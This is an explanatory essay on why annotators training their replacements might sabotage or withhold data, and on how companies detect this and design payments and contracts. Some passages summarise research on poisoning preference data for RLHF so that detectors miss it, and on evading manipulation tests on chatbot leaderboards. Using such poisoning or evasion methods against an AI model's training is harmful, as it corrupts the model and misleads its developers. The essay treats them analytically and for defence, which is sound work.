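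In another version, the coloured squares varied in transparency, which makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green. But 27.8% of the fakers got noticeably more or fewer right as the squares became fainter, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. A company could try something similar by varying how difficult a task looks without changing how difficult it is. But real annotators rarely perform at exactly 50%, so the company would find it harder to know what an honest pattern looks like.

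### Timing, revisions and changes over time

How an annotator works can suggest whether she knew the right answer. If she selects the better reply, waits and then changes to the worse one, she may have known which was better. Very fast answers are more typical of shirking. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, sort spammers into three types by their behaviour. One of their measures uses a Markov chain, which models how each answer depends on the one before.

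These patterns also have innocent explanations. For example, the Upwork annotators who were apparently trying to look confident worked more slowly and made more mistakes.

A sudden drop in an annotator's accuracy after she learns that the system will replace her is better evidence, because it compares her work with her own earlier work. But small samples can mislead here too. Suppose each annotator answers 100 gold questions before the announcement and 100 after it, and everyone's true accuracy stays at 85%. About 30 in every 1,000 annotators would still score at least ten points lower the second time by chance. A drop may also have a cause other than the announcement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the factors that affect people's judgments.

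If the announcement makes every annotator's work worse in the same way, comparing annotators with each other won't reveal the decline. Gold questions can, because their correct answers don't change with the team's mood.

A careful saboteur may escape detection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which chatbot gave the better reply. The researchers compared each simulated voter's choices with those of ordinary users, using a test set to flag 1% of ordinary voters by mistake. The test caught manipulators who favoured one model and otherwise voted at random, but missed those who otherwise followed the public rankings. Publishing slightly wrong rankings made these imitators easier to catch, but also made the rankings less useful to other users. An employer can avoid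 this trade-off by not showing annotators how their colleagues voted.

### Tracing a fault back to its labels

A developer can also start from the trained model's mistakes. Influence functions estimate how a model's error on a set of trusted examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. The influence of label i is

−g · H⁻¹ · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the direction in which label i pushes up its own error as the model's weights change, g is the same thing for the trusted examples, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A positive result means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted examples.

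Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could detect corrupted labels among the 15,000 comparisons used to train a reward model. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer replies, and the method detected these with an AUC of 0.80. When they flipped 4.2% to favour flattering replies, the AUC was 0.71. Most of the other detectors they tried reached about 0.6.

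The researchers then applied the method to the original dataset, without adding any errors. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, human reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels to be wrong. A company could use this method to find errors much faster than by reviewing labels at random, but it would often be wrong if it punished people for every suspicious label.

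As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With examples from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. The examples also had to target the right fault. To find a bias towards long replies, for instance, the researchers used concise ones. A developer looking for inverted hardship labels would need trusted hardship cases, and the specialists under suspicion may be the only people able to write them. The developer would also need records that link each label to a person.

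### Tests on real annotators and poisoned pairs

Few datasets identify the bad annotators, because researchers usually delete their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two they could use. In one, 123 people rated conversations for safety, and quality checks identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was an opinion survey in which 40 of 207 people were spammers.

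Fleisig and colleagues tried three common methods of ranking annotators by reliability. On the survey, removing the lowest-ranked people was never a more accurate way to classify annotators than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two of the methods helped a little, but only when they removed a small share of people. Most spammers gave much the same mix of answers as everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat a single answer, whereas some methods rely on spammers answering randomly.

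The methods often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead. In the safety data, for example, someone might consistently see harm where most people don't, and a filter that looks for disagreement would count this as error. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers alone. That would not have been enough to remove all the spammers in either dataset.

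Which annotators are removed can change what a system learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They see inconsistency as a sign that people had no real opinion. Filtering improves the data if they are right, but would make it worse if the inconsistent annotators were the ones who had noticed that a case was difficult.

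Poisoning can be even harder to find when the labels are correct. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), attackers subtly altered images so that an honest preference for one of them would teach an image generator something unwanted. When people who didn't know about the attack relabelled the poisoned pairs, they chose the same image 91.67% of the time. The researchers also tested six statistical detectors. Each found fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of clean ones, and the best found 23.8% when set to wrongly flag 5%. An ordinary rater can't alter the images, so this attack is more relevant to workers who supply whole examples.

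### Why most suspects may be innocent

When sabotage is rare, even a test that is usually right can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators are saboteurs. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 18 of them, along with 5% of the 980 innocent annotators, or 49 people. Only 27% of the 67 people flagged would be saboteurs.

The figure of 20 saboteurs is invented, since nobody knows how many annotators sabotage their work, and the assumed accuracy is optimistic. A test only as good as the best detector in *The Alignment Illusion* would catch about 5 of the 20 and flag the same 49 innocent people. If there were no saboteurs, everyone it flagged would be innocent. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for poisoned image-and-text data removed clean examples even from datasets that contained no poison.

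Psychologists can rely more on similar tests because faking is probably much more common among the people they examine. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of insurance claimants had abnormal scores on effort tests. If 44.6% of 1,000 annotators were saboteurs, the test with 90% sensitivity would flag 401 of them and 28 innocent people, so 94% of those flagged would be saboteurs.

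A second test helps if it relies on different evidence. An equally accurate and independent test of the 67 suspects would flag about 16 saboteurs and 2 or 3 innocent people. But two tests that measure disagreement with colleagues aren't independent, and an honest person with unusual views could fail both.

### When there is nothing to compare

Most of these methods need either a known answer or another person who can judge the same item. A company may have neither for its most valuable expert. If only one support agent understands the hardship rules, nobody else can write gold questions to test her or label the same cases for comparison. An AI system could check her answers against published law or general professional standards, but not against a rule that only she knows.

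The agent who settles hardship cases by phone could pass every one of these tests, because withholding knowledge leaves no wrong answers to find. The company might notice the gap by comparing the training logs with another record, for example if the billing system shows 200 waived fees a month and the logs contain no conversation about any of them. The comparison wouldn't reveal her motive, since customers with money problems may prefer to call.

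### The cost of accusing and watching people

A company can protect its data without accusing anyone. It can leave out the labels of all 67 suspects, which loses less than 7% of its data if everyone labels the same amount, or it can have other people redo them. But if the honest suspects share an unusual opinion, the system will no longer learn from it.

Suspending people costs much more. A typical American data worker would lose about $5,300 in pay during a three-month suspension, so suspending the 49 innocent annotators would cost them about $260,000 in total. Many data workers already find the standards for staying in good standing unclear, and a test they can't see or appeal would make them less clear. Companies have a reason to keep their gold questions secret, but they can still show a suspended annotator the answers that led to her suspension and let her explain them.

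Closer monitoring can also make workers less willing to help, as the protests at Meta suggest. Caterpillar's workers seem to have cut back on effort that was hard to check. If annotators respond the same way, more gold questions and closer tracking could reduce false labels but lead more people to withhold their best knowledge.

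## Can payment rules make truthful answers the best choice?

A company can try to pay annotators so that honest answers earn them the most, rather than looking for bad answers afterwards. Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if a worker expects to earn more by answering truthfully than in any other way. A bonus for getting gold questions right can do this, but only where the company already knows some answers. Since the early 2000s, researchers have designed rules that score each worker against other workers, so the company doesn't need to know any answers. Nearly all of these rules assume that the worker cares only about pay and effort, which isn't true of someone who could lose her job because of her answers.

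### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious rule, paying two workers whenever they agree, can reward false answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of people and a bad one 45%. Someone who dislikes the product should still expect a 54% chance that the next person will like it. If she is paid for agreeing, she will therefore say that she liked it too.

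Under their alternative, peer prediction, the company uses her answer to forecast the next person's, then pays her according to how accurate the forecast is. In one version, her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next person's actual answer. If she admits to disliking the product, the company forecasts a 54% chance that the next person likes it, and her expected score is −0.69. If she pretends to have liked it, the company forecasts 71%, which she knows is too high, and her expected score falls to about −0.75. The company can add a fixed amount so that nobody owes money.

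The worker doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the company's calculations and expect the next person to be honest. The company also needs to know in advance how common good products are and how often people like good and bad ones. It might be able to estimate this for restaurant reviews from past ratings, but it probably has little data for a new type of chatbot reply.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking people two questions. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that each person gives an answer and also estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

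ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of annotators call a reply harmful, but everyone predicted 20%. Calling it harmful earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and calling it harmless earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An annotator who finds the reply harmful will usually expect that opinion to be more common than the whole group predicts, even if she knows she is in the minority. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and update them correctly, which real people don't do.

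### Agreement minus luck

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) designed a rule that needs only the workers' answers, as long as each worker does several similar tasks. The company checks whether two workers agree on an item they both labelled, then subtracts how often their answers match on unrelated items, where any match is luck.

Suppose two workers each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the items and "no" for the other half. The workers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One worker's answer on an item matches the other's answer on an unrelated item half the time.

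| What the workers do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One inverts her answers | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both invert their answers | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

More generally, if the workers' answers are right with probabilities p and q, each scores 2(p − ½)(q − ½) on average. A worker does best by being as accurate as possible if her colleague is right more than half the time, and by being wrong as often as possible if he is right less than half the time.

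Subtracting the matches expected by chance stops two lazy workers from profiting by always saying yes, but it doesn't stop two annotators from profiting by copying the same chatbot. If the chatbot says yes half the time, they agree on every shared item and match only half the time on different items, so they earn nearly three times as much as honest workers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this general weakness in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* and mention a proposal to check some answers against the truth instead. When they wrote, few annotators had a shared source of answers as good as a chatbot.

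Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule covers only yes-or-no questions and assumes that workers who try are at least as accurate as a coin toss. Shnayder and colleagues extend it to questions with more than two possible answers. For example, a company that asks whether a face looks joyful, happy or sad has to know which answers different workers tend to give for the same face, or estimate this from many tasks. Under the extended rule, no strategy earns workers more than answering honestly, and answering without looking earns them less. Both rules assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone looks at them.

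Rare cases weaken the incentive to be honest. If only 2% of customers qualify for a hardship exception, two honest agents who are 80% accurate score 0.014, because nearly all their agreement would be expected by chance. An agent who refuses everybody scores 0. To make the incentive as strong as it is when half of customers qualify, the company would have to pay about 13 times as much per point.

Luck also affects individual bonuses. With balanced items, about 14% of honest workers would have a negative total after ten. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, used three million grades that online students gave each other to simulate how much scores vary under different rules. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules that make honesty the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, however they feel about risk.

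### Adding the worker's job

Shnayder and colleagues explicitly assume that a worker's answers affect her only through her pay. So their theory doesn't cover a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. A worker who trains her replacement also has a stake in her answers beyond what she is paid for them.

Suppose the company pays b dollars per point of score, and each inverted answer is worth g dollars to the worker because it makes her job safer. If she alone inverts her answers, her score drops from 0.18 to −0.18. She loses 0.36b and gains g, so the bonus deters her only if

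0.36b > g.

The bonus rate b therefore has to be at least 2.8 times g. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest that when raters have a conflict of interest, all the payments should be multiplied until they outweigh it. They warn that larger payments may lead people to put in more effort than the company wants to pay for.

For most annotators, g is tiny. The copywriter with $20,000 at stake would lose 20 cents in expected income by labelling accurately on a large project, or 0.02 cents per label if she supplies 1,000 labels. A bonus rate of 0.06 cents per point is enough to outweigh that loss.

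A sole expert is much more expensive to persuade. Suppose she also has $20,000 at stake, and could cut her chance of being replaced by 50 percentage points by inverting 200 labels. Sabotage is then worth $10,000 to her, or $50 per label, and b has to exceed $139. At that rate she would earn about $25 per honest label and owe about $25 per inverted one. If the company can't fine her, it has to add $25 to every label and pay her $10,000 in total for honest work, because she must stand to lose at least as much pay by lying as she could gain by protecting her job. The company might still find this worthwhile if the system saves it several years of her salary.

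But it would have trouble applying the rule to her because there is no second expert to compare her with. Peer comparison is easiest on large projects, where g is small and workers have little reason to sabotage anything.

Companies also don't know how large g is for a particular person. If they set b high enough for the worker with the most to lose, they overpay everyone else and make copying a chatbot more tempting. At $139 per point, two colleagues who switch from honest work to the same chatbot would each earn about $44 more per label. The calculation also assumes that the worker is indifferent to risk. Someone with a mortgage may worry about losing her job far more than the expected loss suggests, so a bonus that satisfies the formula may still be too small.

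### When colleagues have the same interest

The formula assumes that the other worker is honest. If both invert their answers, they score the same as if both had told the truth, and their jobs are safer. No bonus can change this, because b multiplies both scores equally. Raising b increases the pay a worker would lose by returning to honest answers alone.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) cites a proof that, without extra information about the true answers, a rule can't pay honest workers more than workers who all relabel their answers in the same way. The resulting tie is mostly harmless when workers have no outside interest, since they have no reason to agree to swap every yes and no.

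Suppose three of five specialists invert their labels, and the company compares each person with the other four. Each inverter is compared with two honest colleagues and two other inverters, so her expected score is 0 whatever she does, and the bonus no longer discourages her from inverting. Each honest specialist is compared with one honest colleague and three inverters, so her expected score is −0.09, and she would lose money for disagreeing with the inverters.

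Scoring workers partly against known answers would help. If everyone else inverts, an honest specialist scores −0.18 against her colleagues but 0.30 against an answer key. Even if she has no job to protect, known answers must carry more than 37.5% of the weight in her bonus before honesty pays better than inverting too. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each worker's comparison partner at random after the answers are in, to make it harder for two people to collude. That would do little against a team whose members all have the same interest and have agreed to invert everything.

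### Tests with real people

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on people who had a financial reason to lie. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. In some groups, the people with the highest truth-serum scores won $25, while in others a random third won $25. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

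| Who won the $25 | No payment for claims | 10 cents per claim |
|---|---|---|
| A random third | 20% | 42% |
| The top third by truth-serum score | 14% | 14% |

Paying participants for claims doubled false claims, and the truth serum removed the whole effect. Participants who earned 10 cents per claim while competing for the truth-serum prize still recognised about as many real items as the first group did. But Weaver and Prelec set the amounts so that honesty paid better. Claiming to know everything would have earned a participant an extra $4.17, while the chance of winning the prize was worth $8.33. The experiment shows that people respond when the bonus exceeds what they would gain by lying, but it didn't test what they would do if a job were worth more than the bonus.

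The instructions alone may also have persuaded people to answer honestly, since participants heard that the method rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. In a later experiment, 27 people saw their payments after each answer but got no explanation of the rule. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments.

The truth serum can also reward lying. When Weaver and Prelec applied it to the people who earned 10 cents per claim and hadn't heard of the scoring, claiming to recognise an invented item scored better than denying it (0.23 against 0.08), because so many people had lied that false claims were more common than respondents predicted. The rule can't correct honest errors either. In another of their experiments, 54% of people with truth-serum payments still said they recognised "interjunction", a made-up grammar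 term that sounds like "interjection".

Researchers agree less about whether workers coordinate on useless answers in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment with peer prediction, in which several people played a game together over many rounds. Shnayder and colleagues consider it compelling evidence that the problem is real. They also cite a study by Faltings and others in which the problem didn't seem to arise, but point out that its participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes coordination harder. Workers have only two possible answers when a company asks them which of two replies is better.

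Tests of these rules are still fairly rare, and many find weak effects, partly because the rules are difficult to explain.

### Rules for preference labels

Preference labels don't fit the multi-task rule well, because comparisons aren't interchangeable. If most people prefer reply A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C too. Chen and colleagues use this pattern to set payments. When an annotator compares A with B, the company finds one colleague who compared B with a third reply, C, and another who compared A with C. An annotator who honestly prefers A should expect C to do better against B than against A. If she chooses A, she therefore earns money when the first colleague chose C and the second chose A, loses the same amount when the first chose B and the second chose C, and gets nothing otherwise.

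Suppose the three replies have a true order, every order is equally likely, and each annotator gets any comparison right 80% of the time. If an annotator judges that A is better than B, a colleague has a 56% chance of preferring C to B and a 44% chance of preferring C to A. If the company pays $2 for the good combination and deducts $2 for the bad one, an honest answer earns 24 cents on average, a guess earns nothing and an inverted answer loses 24 cents. The worker then gains by inverting her answer only if doing so is worth more than 48 cents to her.

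Each annotator needs to judge only one pair, but the company has to collect extra comparisons to complete the triangles. Chen and colleagues calculated what their rule would have paid people in existing data on sushi preferences and music listening. Honest answers would have earned more than dishonest ones, even though the data didn't fully match the rule's assumptions. These people never saw the payments, so the result doesn't show how anyone would respond to them.

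Two other proposals come closer to an ordinary employment contract. In the golden-question paper by Liu and colleagues, each annotator receives a base salary and a bonus for passing a test on hidden gold questions. Liu and colleagues, who proposed showing annotators the same items twice, also study simple contracts based on how annotators do on those repeated items. In both models, the annotator chooses how careful to be, from guessing to full attention. The models cover shirking but not poisoning, because no annotator in them can do worse than guess.

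A golden-question bonus can easily account for an annotator's outside interest. If a careful annotator passes 95% of the time and one who inverts her answers always fails, the bonus must exceed the value of sabotage divided by 0.95. That threshold is about 21 cents for the copywriter on a huge project and $10,526 for the expert with $10,000 to gain. The expert could also answer the gold questions honestly and invert answers only on topics those questions don't cover.

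Under the contract based on repeated items, she could invert everything and still collect the full bonus.

### Limiting what a liar can achieve

A company can also leave pay alone and change how the system learns from the labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators care about how the finished system behaves. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a system she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

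They show that some existing methods fail this test, using an example like this one. One annotator cares only about thoroughness and another only about brevity. The system can adopt style A, which gives each of them 0.5 points of satisfaction, or style B, which gives the first 0.75 and the second nothing. If both are honest, the system adopts A because its total is 1 point and B's is 0.75. But suppose the first annotator pretends to hate brevity as much as she loves thoroughness. Style A now appears to give her nothing, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system adopts B. She gains 0.25 points by lying, and her colleague loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

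Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by lying, can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With ten annotators, that is 10%. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always obey one particular annotator or choose between two fixed options. Both can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

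Their compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately, then use the median for each preference instead of the average. Suppose five specialists think a system's leniency should be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The average and the median are both 6. If the first specialist claims to want 0, the average drops to 5.2, closer to the 4 she wants, but the median stays at 6.

The full method also allows for uncertainty in each estimate, so an annotator may still gain a little by lying. The most she can gain halves when everyone supplies four times as many labels. Limiting the gain from lying reduces accuracy in two ways. The median can differ from the average, though this problem shrinks as the number of annotators grows. Errors in estimating each person's preferences also matter more with a larger group, so a company that doubles the number of annotators needs up to four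 times as many labels from each to keep the resulting loss of accuracy constant. The results hold only in a simplified setting in which a few measurable features determine how much each person likes a reply and the system can adjust those features independently.

The guarantee has a more basic limitation. It encourages workers to report which system they want, and workers who fear replacement may want one that fails. If a support agent marks every refusal as the better reply because she wants the assistant to be useless, her answers are truthful under this model. The median limits her influence if she is alone, but if three of five specialists want the same thing, the median will be the result they want.

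### Knowledge nobody asks about

All these rules base payments on workers' answers. If the company doesn't ask about something, a worker earns the same whether or not she knows it. The support agent who always asks one extra question to find out who qualifies for a hardship exception could label 1,000 cases honestly, earn the highest possible bonus and never mention the question. Raising the bonus would increase what she earns from labeling but wouldn't give her any reason to reveal how she works, and she does better by keeping quiet if that makes her job even slightly safer.

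Miller and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A restaurant guide that asks only about food will learn nothing about the service. They also warn that unreported knowledge can distort the answers the company gets. For example, an economist on a research panel may know how the panel's computer scientists will react to a proposal. If her pay depends on predicting their ratings, she may report their opinion instead of her own. They suggest asking about each subject separately, but a company can do this only if it knows which subjects matter.

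An open question, such as "What else should the system know?", gives the agent a chance to volunteer her method, but it also creates a new payment problem. If the company pays per suggestion, agents will pad their answers. If it pays only for suggestions that colleagues also make, an agent who knows something unusual earns nothing for sharing it. An expert reviewer could judge whether a new suggestion is plausible, but not whether the agent has left out a better one.

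The company can learn more by testing the trained system on real hardship cases, where gaps in its knowledge show up as mistakes. A bonus for successful training could give the agent a reason to prevent those mistakes before anyone knows what to ask her.

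## Which contract terms make cooperation worthwhile?

Gans and Landry work out how large a bonus for successful training has to be to make cooperation worthwhile, and what happens if the company pays only a wage. The worker in their model has three options. She can shirk, producing nothing and teaching the system nothing. She can cooperate, which means doing the job in a way that lets the system learn. Or she can do her ordinary work but obstruct the training, for example by leaving exceptions unlabelled or dealing with customers on unrecorded channels.

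### Why the wage has to rise

The model builds on one that the economists Shapiro and Stiglitz published in 1984. In that model, companies can't watch workers constantly, so they pay more than workers could get elsewhere, which gives workers something to lose if they are caught shirking. A simplified version of the calculation starts with the job as it was before AI.

Let V be the worker's rent, which here is everything she can expect to earn from the job minus the cost of her effort. Effort costs her c a year, she discounts future money at a rate r, and the company catches shirkers at a rate λ. Shirking saves her c a year but exposes her to an expected loss of λV, so she works only if λV is at least c. The smallest rent that keeps her working, and the wage that provides it, are

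V = c/λ and wage = c + rV = c(r + λ)/λ.

If c = 1, r = 0.1 and λ = 1 (a shirker keeps the job for a year on average), the rent is 1 and the wage is 1.1.

Now the company installs a system that learns from her work. If she cooperates, training finishes at a rate μ, and her job ends. A shirker doesn't run that risk, because she gives the system nothing to learn from. Working therefore costs her c plus an expected loss of μV, and she does it only if λV is at least c + μV. The wage also has to make up for the chance that the job ends, so it becomes c + (r + μ)V. This gives

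V = c/(λ − μ) and wage = c(r + λ)/(λ − μ).

With μ = 0.5, training takes two years on average. The rent doubles to 2 and the wage to 2.2. The worker is better off than if the AI didn't exist, even though its purpose is to replace her. Dismissal is a weaker threat because her own work will end the job anyway, so the company has to pay more to get the same effort.

Cullen and colleagues' withholding model predicts that AI lowers wages, but it covers a later moment than Gans and Landry's model. Gans and Landry assume that a worker agrees on her pay before the system has learned anything, while Cullen and colleagues assume that workers bargain again afterwards, when the company can do without them. Gans and Landry think both effects could occur in one deployment, with wages rising during training and then falling for anyone who stays. Neither team tested its prediction on the wages of people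 who were training a system.

The higher rent also depends on the worker being the system's only teacher. If hundreds of colleagues train the same system, and training will finish in two years whatever she does, shirking no longer protects her job, so the rent needed to keep her working goes back to 1. The company still has to raise the wage to 1.6 because the job won't last as long, but she ends up no better off than before. She also has no reason to obstruct the training. The model therefore fits a specialist better than an annotator on a large project.

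### How fast the company would train

A company that pays only wages may not want the fastest possible training. Suppose the worker produces 2 a year, and the finished system would produce the same amount forever at no cost. The table shows the company's total expected profit at different training speeds, discounted at 10% a year. The last column adds a bonus of 1, which the worker receives when training is complete.

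| Training rate μ | Average time to finish | Wage without bonus | Worker's rent without bonus | Company's profit without bonus | Company's profit with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.1 | 1 | 9.0 | – |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 1.4 | 1.25 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 years | 2.0 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 years | 5.5 | 5 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 years | 22 | 20 | −1.0 | 18.0 |

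Without the bonus, the company does best when the system learns at a rate of 0.45. Beyond that, faster training adds more to the worker's rent than to the total value she and the company share. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit. If the system learned at a rate of 0.95 and the company couldn't slow it down, the company would lose money by hiring anyone. Nobody would then do the job, and the system would never learn it.

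A slower AI system can have the opposite effect, creating a job that pays more than the worker produces. Someone who produces only 1.05 a year isn't worth hiring at the ordinary wage of 1.1. But if her work also trains a system at a rate of 0.5, the company can pay her 2.2, lose money on her for about two years and still profit overall.

Obstruction is the other limit on speed. An obstructing worker makes the same effort and earns the same wage as a cooperative one. The only difference is that she loses the job when the company catches her, rather than when training finishes. A worker therefore obstructs whenever training would finish sooner, on average, than the company would catch her. Raising her wage doesn't help, because she earns the higher wage whether she cooperates or obstructs.

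Suppose a support agent handles difficult cases by phone to keep them out of the logs, and the company would take four years on average to notice. The company then has to spread training over at least four years, even if the technology could finish in one. When a sole expert withholds knowledge, there are no wrong answers to find, so training could have to be much slower still.

In this model, no worker obstructs the training, because the company has slowed it enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The absence of sabotage at a workplace is therefore weak evidence that workers' incentives don't matter there. The incentives' only visible effect may be that the project takes longer than it needs to.

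### What a completion bonus changes

A bonus at the end of training compensates the worker for losing her job. If the bonus equals the rent she would have without AI, which is 1 in the example, she loses nothing when the system is finished. Her wage falls from 2.2 back to 1.1, and her rent from 2 back to 1. Both limits on training speed also disappear, so the company trains the system as fast as it can.

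A smaller bonus helps in part. At a training rate of 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 would lower the wage to 1.65 and the rent to 1.5. It would also shorten the time that the phone-using agent can impose on the company from four years to two and a half.

The company saves money this way, and the worker gives up the extra rent she would have earned on wages alone. Workers may therefore prefer a high wage during training, as long as the company would actually pay it. A bonus of 1 is still large, worth about eleven months of the old wage. If the company could catch a shirker within three months instead of a year, the rent would be lower and a bonus of about three months' pay would be enough, though even that is probably more than Disney's handover bonus.

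The worker also has to believe she will get the bonus. Gans and Landry point out that the company gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. It could say that the system isn't finished or that a colleague's data completed it. It could also replace the project with a new one built on the old one's outputs. A worker who expects this will put little value on the bonus and behave as if the company paid only wages.

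A contract could instead require the company to pay the worker severance whenever it eliminates her job, which is easier to prove than whose data finished the system. In the model, severance works as well as a completion bonus if it is large enough and she forfeits it when the company dismisses her for shirking or obstruction. The company would then have a reason to accuse her falsely to avoid paying, so she would need a way to challenge the dismissal.

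A promise of redeployment can have the same effect. If the next job is worth as much to the worker as the old one, she loses nothing by finishing the training. But the company chooses that job after she has finished, and a contract can't easily define an equally good job. Retention pay is easier to specify, but it rewards workers for staying, and they can stay until the last day without sharing much of what they know. Meta's large share grants to engineers seem to have been retention pay.

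No published study appears to have measured whether severance, retention pay, completion bonuses or redeployment promises improve the data that workers provide. Nordqvist notes that Gans and Landry's paper doesn't compare real bonus schemes or test redeployment, retraining or a negotiated timeline. The survey workers who turned down $10 for their old answers may have wanted more than a token payment, but the researchers didn't offer them a share in the result or any protection for their future income.

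*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) includes an experiment on what employers promise when they introduce new technology. Participants imagined that a company was about to introduce a tool to speed up their core work, and that a colleague was worried about job cuts. In one version, the employer replied that managers would collect everyone's feedback and build it into the plan. In another, it promised a higher bonus to people who used the tool to become more efficient. The employer didn't address job cuts in either reply. The bonus rewards workers for using a tool rather than for teaching one, so it could encourage them to work faster and document less.

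### Who should own the data?

Bonuses leave the company in control of what it records. The alternative is to give workers some control over their data, so that the company has to buy it. Employers in the United States currently make most decisions about this data. Cullen and colleagues explain that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work, and that state consumer privacy laws often exclude data created on the job. They cite an OECD survey in which 90% of the American firms that collected data by monitoring workers said workers couldn't opt out.

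They model four rules, which differ mainly in what the company can still use if it fails to agree with a worker on her later wage.

- If the employer owns the data, it keeps everything, including the records of the worker who leaves.
- Under a ban, it can't train on anyone's work, so there is no AI to fall back on.
- Under individual ownership, it loses the data of the worker it fails to agree with, but keeps everyone else's.
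- Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one union, and if the talks fail, the company loses all of their data and all of their labour.

Suppose three support agents each produce 10 in each of two periods, and have the same bargaining power as the company. A system trained on the best agent's work would produce 12 in each agent's place. As in the earlier two-agent example, each can conceal up to 4 units of knowledge at a cost of 0.2 per unit.

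| Rule | First wage | Later wage | Worker's total | Company's total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Employer owns the data, everyone shares | 5 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Employer owns the data, everyone conceals | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4 (after 0.8 for concealing) | 11.2 |
| Individual ownership | 5 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Collective ownership | 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |

Individual ownership removes a worker's reason to conceal anything, because her data can only add to what she can charge. But in this example, ownership is worth nothing to her. The company can tell each agent that it already has recordings from two others and that the system will be just as good without hers. The company would lose 12 − 12 = 0 without her, and her later wage is half of that loss, so it is also 0.

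Cullen and colleagues call this a competition externality. An agent who sells her data weakens the others' position and has no reason to take that into account. The researchers prove that with at least three equally skilled workers whose data are perfect substitutes, individual ownership always leaves workers worse off than a ban. More bargaining power doesn't solve this, because one worker's data adds no value beyond what the others' data provides, so she would get nothing even if she could claim all the value hers adds.

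An expert whose knowledge nobody else has is in a much better position. If the system needed all three agents' data to work, the same bargaining rule would give each agent a later wage of 8, because without her data the company would lose her share of the AI's output and some of her colleagues' too. She would prefer individual ownership to a union, which would get her 6. A law that gave every worker the right to sell her own data could therefore benefit sole experts but do little for people who do common jobs.

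Workers like individual ownership best. Cullen and colleagues described a ban, individual ownership and collective ownership to the survey participants who had seen the video about training data. Their chart shows 63.8% in favour of individual ownership, though they round this up to about 70% in the text. Collective ownership had 46.0% support and the most opposition, at 16.6%, while the ban had 45.7% support. Most people wouldn't give up any pay for the rule they liked, but almost 10% would have taken a pay cut of at least a tenth for individual ownership.

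Opinions also aren't very settled. Among people who hadn't seen the video about training data, half agreed that employers should own recordings and documentation of how people do their work, and about 14% disagreed. The video nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from about 6% to 11%.

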